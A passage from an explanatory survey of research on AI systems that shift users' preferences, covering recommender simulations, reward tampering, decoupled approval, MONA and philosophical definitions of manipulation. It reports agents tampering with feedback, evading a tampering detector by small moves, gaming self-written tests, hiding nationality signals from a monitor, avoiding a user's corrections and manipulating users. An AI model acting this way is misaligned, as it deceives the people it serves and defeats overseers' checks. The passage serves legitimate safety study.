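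The drift did not stop, however. Even a feed that picked articles at random changed people's tastes somewhat, because in this simulation people come to like whatever they see. Accurate feeds change tastes faster by showing the same topics repeatedly. The experiment therefore supports the limited claim that removing the incentive eliminates some of the drift with little loss. It can't show whether users were better off, and Farquhar and colleagues say they don't really understand what desirable behaviour towards preferences would be.

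### Freezing a model of the user's tastes

An earlier proposal by Everitt and colleagues removes the same incentive by rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The predictions come from a separately trained model of what the user originally liked. The user's influenced opinions then no longer affect the reward, so the recommender gains nothing by changing them. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it still looks for posts that this user would enjoy. Farquhar and colleagues classify the design as a fixed-state intervention.

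Suppose a recommender chooses a series of five posts, and each post ends with a link to the next. Readers who don't click leave the site. They click on a link to a cat post with probability 0.5. They click on the first link to a panda post with probability only 0.4, but anyone who reads that post becomes so fond of pandas that they click on every later one. The expected numbers of clicks are:

- cats: 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97
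- pandas: 0.4 × 5 = 2.0
- pandas, if tastes stay frozen: 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.66

An agent that maximizes real clicks shows pandas. An agent with a frozen model compares 0.97 with 0.66 and shows cats, so the platform gets about one fewer click per reader. A company that earns money from clicks therefore has a financial reason not to use the method.

Everitt and colleagues warn that the frozen model must also predict what the original user would click on, without including the effect of earlier posts. Ordinary logs would include that effect in the panda example. Out of every 100 readers who see the first panda link, 40 click, and those 40 then see four more links each and click on all 160. The logs show 200 clicks from 260 links, a rate of 77%, compared with 50% for cats. A model trained on these logs would favour pandas, so the recommender would go on changing people's tastes.

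Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on how many clicks each post receives when offered on its own, which would give the correct 40%. But a platform that used only the first post each person saw would discard most of its data. It would also know little about any one person's tastes, and might have to rely on data from other people who had used the feed for years. The "original" tastes in the model would then include some of the feed's past influence.

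### Learning a reward without steering it

An assistant may have to learn what its user wants instead of starting with a fixed reward. The learning process is then the delicate state, because the assistant might gain by steering it towards an easy goal.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with a child who chooses between banking and medicine by asking one parent and treating the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal, so it brings a reward of 10, while medicine brings 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing which parent to ask amounts to choosing a career. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*. Even if asking the mother lost the child 1 point whichever career was right, the child would still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the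 1 from asking the father.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent's experience only reveals which world it is in, and the world alone determines the right reward function:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Here R is a reward function, h is everything the agent has done and observed, and the sum runs over the possible worlds μ. The child's questions meet this condition if the parents are certain to agree but the child doesn't know on what. Asking either parent then uncovers the same fact.

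A weaker condition, *unriggability*, requires only that the agent's actions don't change the reward function it expects to learn on average, which still allows some strange behaviour. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can flip a switch so that it earns reward if the other side wins instead. Either way, there is an even chance that the reward will be for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. But the program can expect more reward with the switch flipped, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

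Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the career example. The agent can walk to a parent to ask which career to pursue, and then to a pile of money or a stethoscope, losing 0.1 points per step. When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent asks neither and goes straight to the money. Its reward function remains an even mixture of the two careers until it asks, and under that mixture the money is worth 4.9 points after the step penalty. Judged by the parents' answer, this earns −0.1, whereas going straight to the stethoscope would earn 0.9. An assistant could fail in the same way by never asking a question whose answer would make its task harder.

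They propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, and explain it with a reward function in an envelope. An agent that has to maximize whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the contents itself, but it gains nothing by doing so if it has to maximize what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on. In a path-specific objective, this is a policy baseline where the agent does nothing by default.

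*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) compares several agent designs in another small simulated world. The agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function initially favours rocks. Walking past the user corrects the function, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles. A standard agent alters the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that judges future outcomes by its present reward function avoids the user and collects rocks if its planning accounts for how a correction would change its later behaviour. If its planning ignores this effect, it neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds. A counterfactual agent, which optimizes the reward function it would have had if it had gone to the user and stayed there, also ends up collecting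 diamonds.

The agent that avoids its user shows what can go wrong when an objective holds tastes fixed. A recommender that scores posts by today's tastes but expects to serve different tastes tomorrow has a reason to prevent people from changing. Ward and colleagues similarly argue that penalizing a system for changing users' preferences can give it a reason to stop people from developing new interests. A path-specific objective avoids this problem by using the default tastes at every later step of the calculation, so the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing a change.

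Tastes also differ from reward functions in their effects. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues assume that the reward function doesn't directly affect the rest of the world. This is plausible for a program on a company's computer, but someone with a new taste buys different things and may visit the site more often. Path-specific objectives allow for such effects, which is one of the main ways Farquhar and colleagues generalize the earlier work.

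Counterfactual rewards have their own drawbacks. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note that the agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the default policy. By the same logic, a student who came to love poetry through an AI tutor would keep getting lessons suited to someone who had never met the tutor. The agent also still has an incentive to find out what the user wants, which could lead it to interrogate people. Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it is almost certainly riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to decide a great deal in advance.

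### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, discuss a personal assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is, and might learn to make that user easier to satisfy. In their solution, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step, carries out one, and asks for feedback on the other. Training changes only the probability of the action that received feedback.

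In the business plan example, the flattering answer outscored the frank one by 14 to 12 because it raised the user's mood from 3 to 9. Suppose instead that the assistant gives each answer half the time, and the user rates an answer chosen independently of the one given. The user's mood then averages 6 whichever answer they are rating, so the frank answer averages 9 + 6 = 15 and the flattering one 5 + 6 = 11, a gap of 4 that equals their difference in quality.

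The general proof is short. Let δ(k) be the user's true approval of the queried action k, and let c be the amount that the agent's influence adds to the feedback. The average training update is then

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)]

where ∇log π(k) is the change to the policy's parameters that makes k more likely. Because c depends on the action taken and the agent draws k independently, the part of the update containing c equals E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]. The second factor is always zero, since the probabilities of all actions must add up to one. The influence therefore has no effect on the average update.

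This works only if the influence raises or lowers the feedback on all actions equally. It also requires that asking about an action has no influence of its own. That is hard to arrange for a chatbot, because the user has to read the flattering answer to rate it. If reading it lifts their mood to 9, the ratings go back to 12 and 14. Having someone else rate the answers might help, because flattery aimed at one person probably has less effect on another.

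Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks records the feedback, and an agent can corrupt it by pushing them. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes and had an average return of 1.0. Two agents with decoupled approval, which used different learning algorithms, tampered in 6% and 12% of episodes and had returns of 13.7 and 11.9. An agent whose feedback was out of its reach had a return of 14.8, but still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident. Some of the improvement came from a shorter planning horizon, since approval agents maximize only the feedback on the current step. When such agents got feedback on the actions they actually took, they tampered in 18% and 26% of episodes.

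The strongest evidence for removing the incentive, rather than punishing the resulting behavior, comes from an agent that lost reward for tampering. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught all tampering when tested on a separate standard agent. But the agent that trained with the detector learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes and avoided having the episode cut short in 46%. The averages come from only two training runs per agent, and a program supplied the approval, so the results are weak evidence about human raters.

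Farquhar and colleagues classify decoupled approval as a policy baseline whose default is another draw from the agent's own policy. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalized an older idea from Chris Olah that also builds its default from the agent's own behaviour. The agent chooses probabilities for its actions, which determine how likely the delicate outcome is. Every action it might take must be the best available, assuming that this likelihood doesn't depend on which action it takes.

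In Taylor's example, the delicate outcome is whether anyone presses an AI's shutdown button. The AI has four possible actions. If nobody presses the button, its utility is the number of paperclips it makes, and if somebody does, it earns utility mainly for shutting down. With p as the probability that somebody presses the button, the actions score as follows:

- shut down immediately: 10p
- press the button, then shut down: 5p
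- make 10 paperclips, after which someone presses the button: 10(1 − p)
- destroy the button and make 9 paperclips: 9(1 − p)

The only consistent solution is p = 0.5, where the AI shuts down half the time and makes ten paperclips the other half. Both actions score 5, compared with 2.5 for pressing the button and 4.5 for destroying it. The AI leaves the button alone, but whether it works is random. Someone replying to Taylor's post asked for something better, an agent that reacts to events correlated with the button without trying to influence it. The ice-cream agent behaves somewhat like this, since it never deliberately pushes anyone in but takes the short path if the person has already fallen in. Its default doesn't depend on its own policy. Farquhar and colleagues require this so that the standard proofs that training converges still apply.

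### Language models

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a language model on a path-specific objective. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a related method that uses a causal graph to train a reward model to ignore irrelevant features such as response length. Ideally, training would compare responses that differ only in length, but such pairs are very hard to create. The method therefore enforces only a necessary condition for ignoring length, which is that part of the reward model's internal representation is statistically independent of it. Even a reward model that ignored length could still reward flattery, because length is a property of the response, whereas mood is an effect on the user. *MONA* also removes incentives, but by shortening the planning horizon.

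The lack of tests matters because the incentive affects language models. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that models trained on simulated user feedback reliably learned to manipulate and deceive.

To use a path-specific objective, the developer of a chat assistant would have to predict how a user would rate an answer if they were in the mood that a default answer would have left them in. Generating the default answer is easy, since an older model could write it. Estimating the mood is much harder, because developers see what users type and how they rate answers, but not how they feel. Ward and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how much the method reduces manipulation in practice, and think this may first require a better understanding of human agency.

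## The case for limiting the horizon or the size of the effect

Developers can choose not to reward the agent for anything that happens after its answer, even if they can't estimate how the answer changes a user's mood. In the cookery example, a recommender that maximizes only the next click has no incentive to anger the reader. Its designers don't have to decide which parts of the reader are delicate, or estimate what the reader would have been like under some default.

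Alternatively, designers can let the agent plan ahead but penalize it for moving users too far from a baseline. This requires a way to measure the change, though not a diagram of the causal paths behind it.

### One-step rewards with an overseer's approval

An agent that ignores the future is of limited use. A tutor that maximizes the score on the next question, for example, has no reason to teach fractions before algebra. *MONA* describes a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, in which the foresight comes from an overseer instead of from the agent's own future rewards. Ordinary training looks for the action with the highest total of present and future reward. MONA looks for the action a that maximizes

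rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

in the current state s. Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer may be a person, another model or a hand-written rule, but must give the approval without observing what the action led to.

Suppose an editor oversees the recommender that has ten posts to show. A cookery post brings 0.5 clicks on average and a political post 0.4. The editor adds 0.2 to the cookery post's score, expecting readers to learn something from it, and subtracts 0.3 from the angry political post's score, so the totals are 0.7 and 0.1. If the editor instead adds to each post's score the number of clicks that actually followed it, the first post in an all-cookery session gets 0.5 + 4.5 = 5, and the first in an all-political session gets 0.4 + 6.4 = 6.8. Ordinary training would produce the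 same totals, and the recommender again gains by making readers angry.

The theorem about MONA's incentives follows from the graphical criterion. In ordinary training, directed paths run from the action through later states to rewards that count towards the agent's total. Under MONA, only the current step's reward and approval count, and no path leads from later states to them. If the state is a user, the agent gains nothing from how that user will feel or behave at the next step. It still has an incentive to influence the user during the current step, and to influence the overseer, who might approve of an action because the agent has made it look wise.

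The Google DeepMind researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and was rewarded if it passed those tests. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same easy test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent was not rewarded in the first step for making the second step easier, and its program did sort the list. Over ten training runs per method, the MONA agents earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The setting was somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to program badly,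 to leave room for training to improve it.

In another setting, the same model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the MONA agents scored about that. The ordinary agents scored more, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in their summaries. They had learned to describe the same facts more negatively if the applicant was English, which signaled whom to reject in the second step. Changing only the nationality on the applications sharply lowered the ordinary agents' scores but not the MONA agents'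 scores.

A variation on the loan task is closer to the problem of influencing users. In this version, the approval the agent received depended on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The agent no longer had an incentive to coordinate with its own later self, but it still had one to coordinate with the fixed copy, so it learned to sway the copy's decision through the tone of the summary. An assistant whose approval depended on whether users bought something would presumably learn to sway them too.

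The remaining setting was a small grid in which an agent could block a camera and then collect the same reward twice. Agents that planned further ahead found this cheat more often. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Designers with a poor overseer therefore have a narrower range of horizons that are long enough for the task but short enough to avoid the cheat.

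MONA doesn't help prevent harmful actions that are rewarded within a single step, such as flattery, the researchers' example. In the business plan case, the user rates each answer straight after reading it, so the flattering answer still scores higher, 14 to 12, however short the horizon is. An overseer could mark it down, but would first have to recognize it as flattery. The length of a step matters for the same reason. An assistant that makes its user dependent on it over the next hundred messages gains nothing from this if a step is one message, but may gain if a step is a whole conversation.

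The method also rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The researchers mention a move that baffled top players of the board game Go when the program AlphaGo made it, but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent can still outperform its overseer. If the approval equals the reward that an expert would collect from that point on, a perfectly optimized agent earns at least as much as the expert. Even so, the researchers advised against using the method on the systems of the time, which they considered too weak to justify the loss in performance.

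### How selection restores the long view

An agent given a one-step reward may still behave as though later steps mattered. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive *hidden* if acting on it would improve the agent's performance but training doesn't lead the agent to do so. They worried that a harmless-looking change to the training procedure could reveal an incentive that a one-step reward had hidden.

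One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains the agent half a point now but loses it a full point next round. An agent that maximizes only the present reward should therefore defect every time and average −0.5 points per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating here means giving up reward now to change the environment to the agent's later advantage. This need not be good behaviour, since it could include showing a political post that gets fewer clicks but makes the reader angry.

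Agents with a one-step reward and a standard learning method defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which copies of the best 20% of agents regularly replace the worst 20%. The agents then often cooperated, especially in large populations. Their own learning still did not account for later rounds, but agents that happened to cooperate scored higher, so the procedure copied them.

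The incentive could return even without a population. In three of five runs, an agent that used Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80–90% of the time despite its one-step reward. Because it usually repeated its previous move, it mostly experienced cooperating just after it had cooperated, for a reward of 0, and defecting just after it had defected, for −0.5. Its estimates therefore attributed the previous action's benefit to the present action.

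The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent gets the benefit of any investment. In the prisoner's dilemma, this brought cooperation close to the level seen without selection, although populations of ten with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy also worked in a test where agents made predictions.

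In a simulated content feed, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later used to test path-specific objectives, population-based training made the recommendations accurate sooner over 20 runs, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, the extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that only fairly capable recommenders found the strategy of changing users' interests. Rotating the recommenders among copies of the feed didn't prevent the extra change.

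This is a problem for any company that chooses its recommender by experiment. Suppose a company trains ten versions to maximize the next click, runs each for a month and keeps the one whose users clicked most. Although each version was trained only for the next click, the choice favours whichever one changed its users in the ways that most increased clicks over the month. The same could happen if the company chose between MONA agents this way.

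### When a shorter horizon makes influence pay

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that a longer horizon lets an agent learn kinds of influence that take many steps and gives it more time to recover any losses from exerting that influence. But with a longer horizon, the agent also faces long-term losses from influence that it would not face with a shorter one. Shortening the horizon can therefore create an incentive to influence users as well as remove one.

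Carroll and colleagues imagine a user, Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would enjoy them after some exposure. The first exposure gives the AI a reward of −100, and each later one gives it 100, so the AI breaks even after two exposures and is ahead from the third. They also prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of tastes and an irreversible change between them. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a long enough horizon makes the change optimal, because the initial loss is fixed while the gain keeps growing. For example, a change that loses 50 clicks and then brings 0.1 extra clicks per post makes up that loss after 500 posts.

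Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as an example of the opposite effect. Suppose readers who trust a site click on 50% of ordinary headlines and 70% of clickbait, but lose that trust after seeing one clickbait headline, and the rates fall to 20% and 30%. A one-step recommender always shows clickbait, because it gets more clicks whether or not readers trust the site. Over ten posts it averages 0.7 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.4 clicks, compared with 5 for ordinary headlines. A recommender that looks ten posts ahead before every choice shows ordinary headlines and leaves readers' trust intact. Carroll and colleagues say that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

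The longer horizon helps here only because distrustful readers click less. If clickbait made readers anxious, and anxious readers clicked more, the same recommender would earn more reward by showing it. The right horizon depends on which harms eventually reduce the reward, and Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users. An overseer's approval could partly make up for this, provided the overseer foresees the loss of trust.

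### Penalizing changes in what users want

In the simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, a one-step recommender pushed users' tastes in the same direction as one that planned ahead, but not as far. The paper therefore proposes predicting how a recommender would change people before deploying it, and penalizing changes that the researchers have no reason to trust.

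A platform records what it showed people and what they chose, but not what they wanted. To get from choices to wants, the researchers assume that people are more likely to choose items they value more:

P(choosing x) ∝ (share of x among the items on offer) × e^(β u·x)

Here u is a list of numbers describing the person's tastes, x is a list of numbers describing the item, u·x is the item's value to that person, and β measures how consistently people choose what they value. A neural network estimates u from the person's history. Training adjusts the network until its estimates, put through this formula, predict the choices people made.

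To forecast a new recommender's effect, the researchers simulated a person using it. They let the recommender pick items, drew a choice from the formula, added that choice to the person's history and estimated their tastes again. Repeating this many times shows how the recommender would tend to change people's tastes.

They don't try to define a bad change. Instead, they name some changes that they somewhat trust, called *safe shifts*, and measure how far a recommender departs from them. The simplest baseline is the user's initial tastes. Another is the tastes that the user would have developed with a feed of random items, which the researchers treat as an approximation to having no recommender at all. Ideally, they would use the tastes of someone who could look through everything on offer and choose freely, but nobody can supply such data. The distance from a baseline is

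D = Σ E[u·x − u_safe·x]

summed over the items that the user chose. If an article is worth 8 to a reader now, but would have been worth 3 to the same reader after a random feed, it adds 5 to the distance.

The penalized version scores each chosen item by adding, with equal weight, its value under the user's current tastes, their initial tastes and their random-feed tastes. The last two terms resemble a path-specific objective because they are based on tastes that the recommender can't alter. But the changed user still does the choosing, and the first term still rewards the recommender for satisfying that changed user. The penalty therefore reduces the gain from changing people but doesn't remove it.

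The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true tastes they could look up. Tastes were directions on a circle. Users started near 130° but behaved most predictably near 270°, so a recommender could earn more by moving them there. The table gives the average total value of the items that users chose:

| Recommender | By the tastes users ended up with at each step | By initial tastes | By random-feed tastes |
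|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender performed best when judged by the tastes it had helped to create and worst when judged by the users' original ones. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers describe engagement as slightly lower, but few companies would consider a drop of that size minor.

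Those recommenders were trained on the simulated users themselves, which no real platform could do safely. When the researchers trained on the network's predictions instead, the penalized long-term recommender did almost as well, with scores of 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. The network was less accurate for unpenalized recommenders. Judged by random-feed tastes, it predicted a score of 2.05 for the long-term one in the table, but the true score was −1.09. It still ranked the penalized version higher, but its largest errors were for the recommenders that changed users most.

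The researchers designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would manipulate tastes, and they acknowledge that this would not happen in every real setting. Real tastes also depend on beliefs about the world, and nobody can look up a real person's tastes to check an estimate. A random feed is not neutral either, because if half of a platform's posts are outrage, half of a random feed will be too, and the resulting taste for outrage will count as safe under the penalty.

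### Rewarding an agent for keeping people the same

The main objection to such penalties, which Ward and colleagues raise, is that an agent can reduce them by preventing people from changing. Krueger and colleagues distinguish an agent with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They think the first kind of agent is often preferable, since people also change their minds because of good arguments or evidence.

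Suppose a reader values football articles at 8 and opera articles at 2, but could come to value them the other way round. Suppose also that the recommender scores an article by adding only its value under the reader's current tastes and its value under their initial tastes. A football article scores 8 + 8 = 16 while the reader's tastes stay the same. Once the reader loves opera, football scores 2 + 8 and opera scores 8 + 2, so either article scores 10. The recommender therefore gains 6 per article by keeping the reader away from opera.

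*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* does not aim for a system that tries to keep preferences static, and it combines several baselines as a hedge. In the example, the random-feed baseline solves the problem if the reader would have come to love opera with a random feed too. The best score is then 18 either way, from football (8 + 8 + 2) if the reader stays the same and from opera (8 + 2 + 8) if they change. But if the reader would discover opera only through a well-chosen recommendation, the extra term favours football, and the best score is 24 if the reader stays the same and 18 if they change. The penalty therefore discourages changes that the recommender brings about, including ones the reader would be glad of, but not changes that would have happened anyway.

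This might be acceptable for a music or news feed, but not for a tutor, whose purpose is to change what students know and, often, what interests them. The tutor's designers would have to exempt the intended changes from the penalty, which still requires listing the intended variables.

### Comparison with an inactive AI

An assistant has no obvious equivalent of a random feed, so a more general baseline is what the person would have been like if the AI had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues define an AI as influencing someone if it changes the probabilities of the paths that person's way of judging things could take, compared with never acting. They consider a strict rule that lets an AI maximize satisfaction only if those probabilities stay exactly the same. In most of their examples, the only policy that obeys the rule is to do nothing.

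They also propose comparing how people would judge the results, rather than how much people change. The AI could then influence someone if every version of that person that might result would consider its policy at least as good as inaction. This permits influence that everyone welcomes. But Bob before his exposure to conspiracy theories would disagree about the policy with Bob after it, so inaction is again the only option.

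*Formal Faux Corrigibility* (Max Harms, 2024), which is about AI that stays open to correction by the people in charge of it, proposes a penalty for changing people's values. As Byrnes explains in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the penalty would lower the AI's score for any difference between a person's values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms offered this as a stopgap because no formal way to separate good advice from manipulation was at hand, and admitted that it would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. Byrnes considers the flaw worse than Harms suggests, because plain facts can also change what people want.

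Inaction is a poor baseline when somebody else is trying to influence the user. Suppose a betting company's adverts would make someone want to gamble, and the assistant installs an ad blocker at that person's request. If the assistant had done nothing, the person would have gambled. The assistant is therefore penalised for protecting them, and could remove the penalty by promoting gambling itself.

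Harms responds by shortening the comparison, so that the AI considers what the person would value if the AI froze for a minute, rather than if it had never acted. The answer is roughly what the person values now, so the ad blocker no longer counts against the assistant. But this comparison would miss slower effects, such as a conversation that changes someone's mind overnight. Over a year, the person's values could also end up far from what they would have been without the AI.

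Another option is to set an allowance for how much the AI may change the user in response to each request. Someone who asks for philosophy lessons presumably accepts about as much change as such lessons usually bring, and the AI would be penalized only for exceeding that amount. But an allowance limits only how much the person changes, so the AI could stay within it while using propaganda instead of argument.

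## The case for influence through reasons and evidence only

A year of philosophy lessons and a year of propaganda might change someone's values by the same amount. Most people would object only to the propaganda, whichever values it changed. Some therefore argue that a rule on influence should concern how a belief or desire changes, rather than which one changes or by how much. Under such a rule, an agent could change the user's mind about anything, as long as it used information and arguments the user can assess.

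The shopping assistant met all three formal conditions even though it lied about a vacuum cleaner's motor. A rule that allows influence only through reasons and evidence forbids that lie, because a lie gives the customer no evidence. The rule permits an honest description, however much it makes the customer want the machine. It also gives a recommender no reason to keep a football fan away from opera.

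Influence by any route other than reasons and evidence would count as manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what those other routes have in common, and the answer affects what a designer would have to build.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, sorts most definitions of manipulation into three rough groups. One group starts from the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. The standard example is an imaginary subliminal advert that makes people buy a Coke without deliberating. But a guilt trip doesn't bypass reason in this sense, since its target still deliberates while feeling the added guilt.

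Looser versions have the opposite problem or miss other cases. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. This covers wording effects, such as patients being readier to accept an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. It doesn't cover nagging, because a parent whose teenager keeps asking for a new phone knows what the teenager is doing. Extending the definition to all non-rational influence would cover nagging, but it would also count dressing up for a job interview as manipulation. Hidden influence is also hard to measure. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that asking people whether a system changed their behaviour can itself prompt them to say yes.

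On the trickery account, a manipulator gives someone a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Shakespeare's Iago fills Othello with unjustified suspicions. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, examines the best-known version of this account, which Robert Noggle proposed in 1996. Noggle holds that beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what people believe they have reason to do, and emotions should draw attention to what matters most in the situation.

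Noggle doubts that there is an objective answer to what meets these standards, since reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance. If the target's standards decided the matter, influencers who didn't know those standards couldn't tell whether they were manipulating. Noggle therefore uses the influencer's standards, just as whether someone is lying depends on what that person believes. Werner objects with the example of Egon, who thinks that the ideal state for everyone else is whatever serves Egon. Egon never moves people away from what he considers ideal, however much he deceives or frightens them, so by this definition he never manipulates anyone.

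The objection is more serious for AI agents. A recommender trained on clicks may have no standard for its users' beliefs and emotions, and any standard it acquired could easily be Egon's. Designers who adopt the trickery account would have to supply the standard themselves and decide, for example, how angry a news story should make its readers. A similar problem led Farquhar and colleagues to treat political beliefs as delicate.

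The trickery account also leaves out charm, nagging and peer pressure, which can work without any falsehood. A third group of philosophers treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a doctor who makes it clear that refusing a drug will upset him. The patient isn't convinced the drug is the best course, but takes it because refusing would be awkward. The pressure account leaves out trickery like Iago's, and most philosophers who favour it claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

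A definition can join trickery and pressure with "or", as Joel Rudinow's did in 1978, but it then doesn't explain why they are the same kind of thing. Noggle argued in 2025 that both work by inducing mistakes, because people who give in to pressure act against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen denies that any definition will work, and holds that influences resemble clear cases of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. If Cohen is right, a rule for AI agents can't have a natural boundary either, and designers would have to choose one.

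### Influence by whatever works

Moti Gorin's example of a politician is difficult for all of these accounts. She gives voters rational arguments, but only because she has worked out that such arguments are the best way to win. She doesn't bypass the voters' reason, trick them or pressure them. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, still thinks she is manipulating them, because she cares only about whether her methods work.

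Klenk defines manipulation as influence that aims at some goal by a method that wasn't chosen to reveal reasons to the target. One of his examples is YouTube's "watch next" algorithm, which selects videos, including extremist ones, because they serve its goal, regardless of whether they give the user any reason to watch. The definition doesn't require intention. A subscription page that makes it hard to cancel can be manipulative because its function is to keep subscribers, even if no designer meant to trap anybody. This makes the definition useful for trained networks, whose intentions are hard to establish.

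For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, this indifference can come directly from the reward. Suppose a shopping assistant earns one point per sale. Honest comparisons persuade 30% of customers and flattery persuades 20%, so it learns to make honest comparisons. If tastes then change so that honest comparisons persuade 25% and flattery persuades 35%, further training will teach it to flatter. Anyone monitoring its conversations before the change would have found only good arguments, which is a practical reason to care why an agent argues honestly, as well as whether it does.

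The difficulty with Klenk's view is its breadth, and he acknowledges that it might class too many generative AI systems as manipulative. A music app that plays songs people enjoy isn't designed to reveal reasons either, and few would call it manipulative. It is also unclear what Gorin's voters have lost, since they heard arguments they could judge for themselves. A rule that concerned only the means of influence would therefore clear the politician, whereas Klenk's definition also covers how she chose those means.

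Klenk suggests comparing the method an influencer chose with the one they would have chosen if their aim had been to reveal reasons. The politician would pass this test with a rational audience, because she would have used the same arguments either way, so the test would have to include audiences that arguments don't persuade. For the shopping assistant, that means testing it on simulated customers who respond to flattery.

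### The route as a condition on a causal graph

In a causal graph, the permitted route is:

action → evidence → belief → choice

Let E be the information and arguments that the agent gives the user, and let B(a, e) be what the user would believe if the agent sent message a and the evidence were e. Two messages containing the same evidence must lead to the same belief, so B(a, e) = B(a′, e) for all a, a′ and e. The message may then affect desires and choices only through belief. This is complete mediation with evidence in place of the intended variables.

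A condition on paths can permit an agent to influence a variable in one way and forbid it in another. Suppose an assistant tells someone that their boiler is leaking carbon monoxide, and they leave the house in fear. The fear comes from a belief and the belief from evidence, so the condition permits this. Now suppose an assistant selling boilers frightens a customer whose boiler is safe by using an alarming tone, and the fear convinces the customer that the boiler is unsafe. The condition forbids this because the fear produces the belief without any evidence. A list of permitted variables would have to include fear in both cases or neither.

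The condition as stated doesn't stop an agent from selecting its evidence. Suppose that good vacuum cleaners pass 80% of reviewers' tests, bad ones pass 40%, and a customer starts with even odds that a machine is good. Each pass then doubles the odds and each failure divides them by three. The machine has passed three tests and failed two, so the full results give odds of 8 to 9, or a probability of 47%. If the assistant mentions only the three passes, the odds are 8 to 1 and the probability is 89%. Every statement is true, and the customer, who doesn't know about the failed tests, reasons correctly from what the assistant said. The designers therefore also need to require that the evidence be a fair selection, and to define "fair".

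The condition is also too strict to satisfy exactly. A surgeon has to mention either survival or death first, and the order may affect the patient's decision even though the evidence is the same. Some defenders of nudges, which are subtle changes to how choices are presented, argue that choosing the wording deliberately can't be manipulative because some wording is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a man on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to push a rival for a job out of the door.

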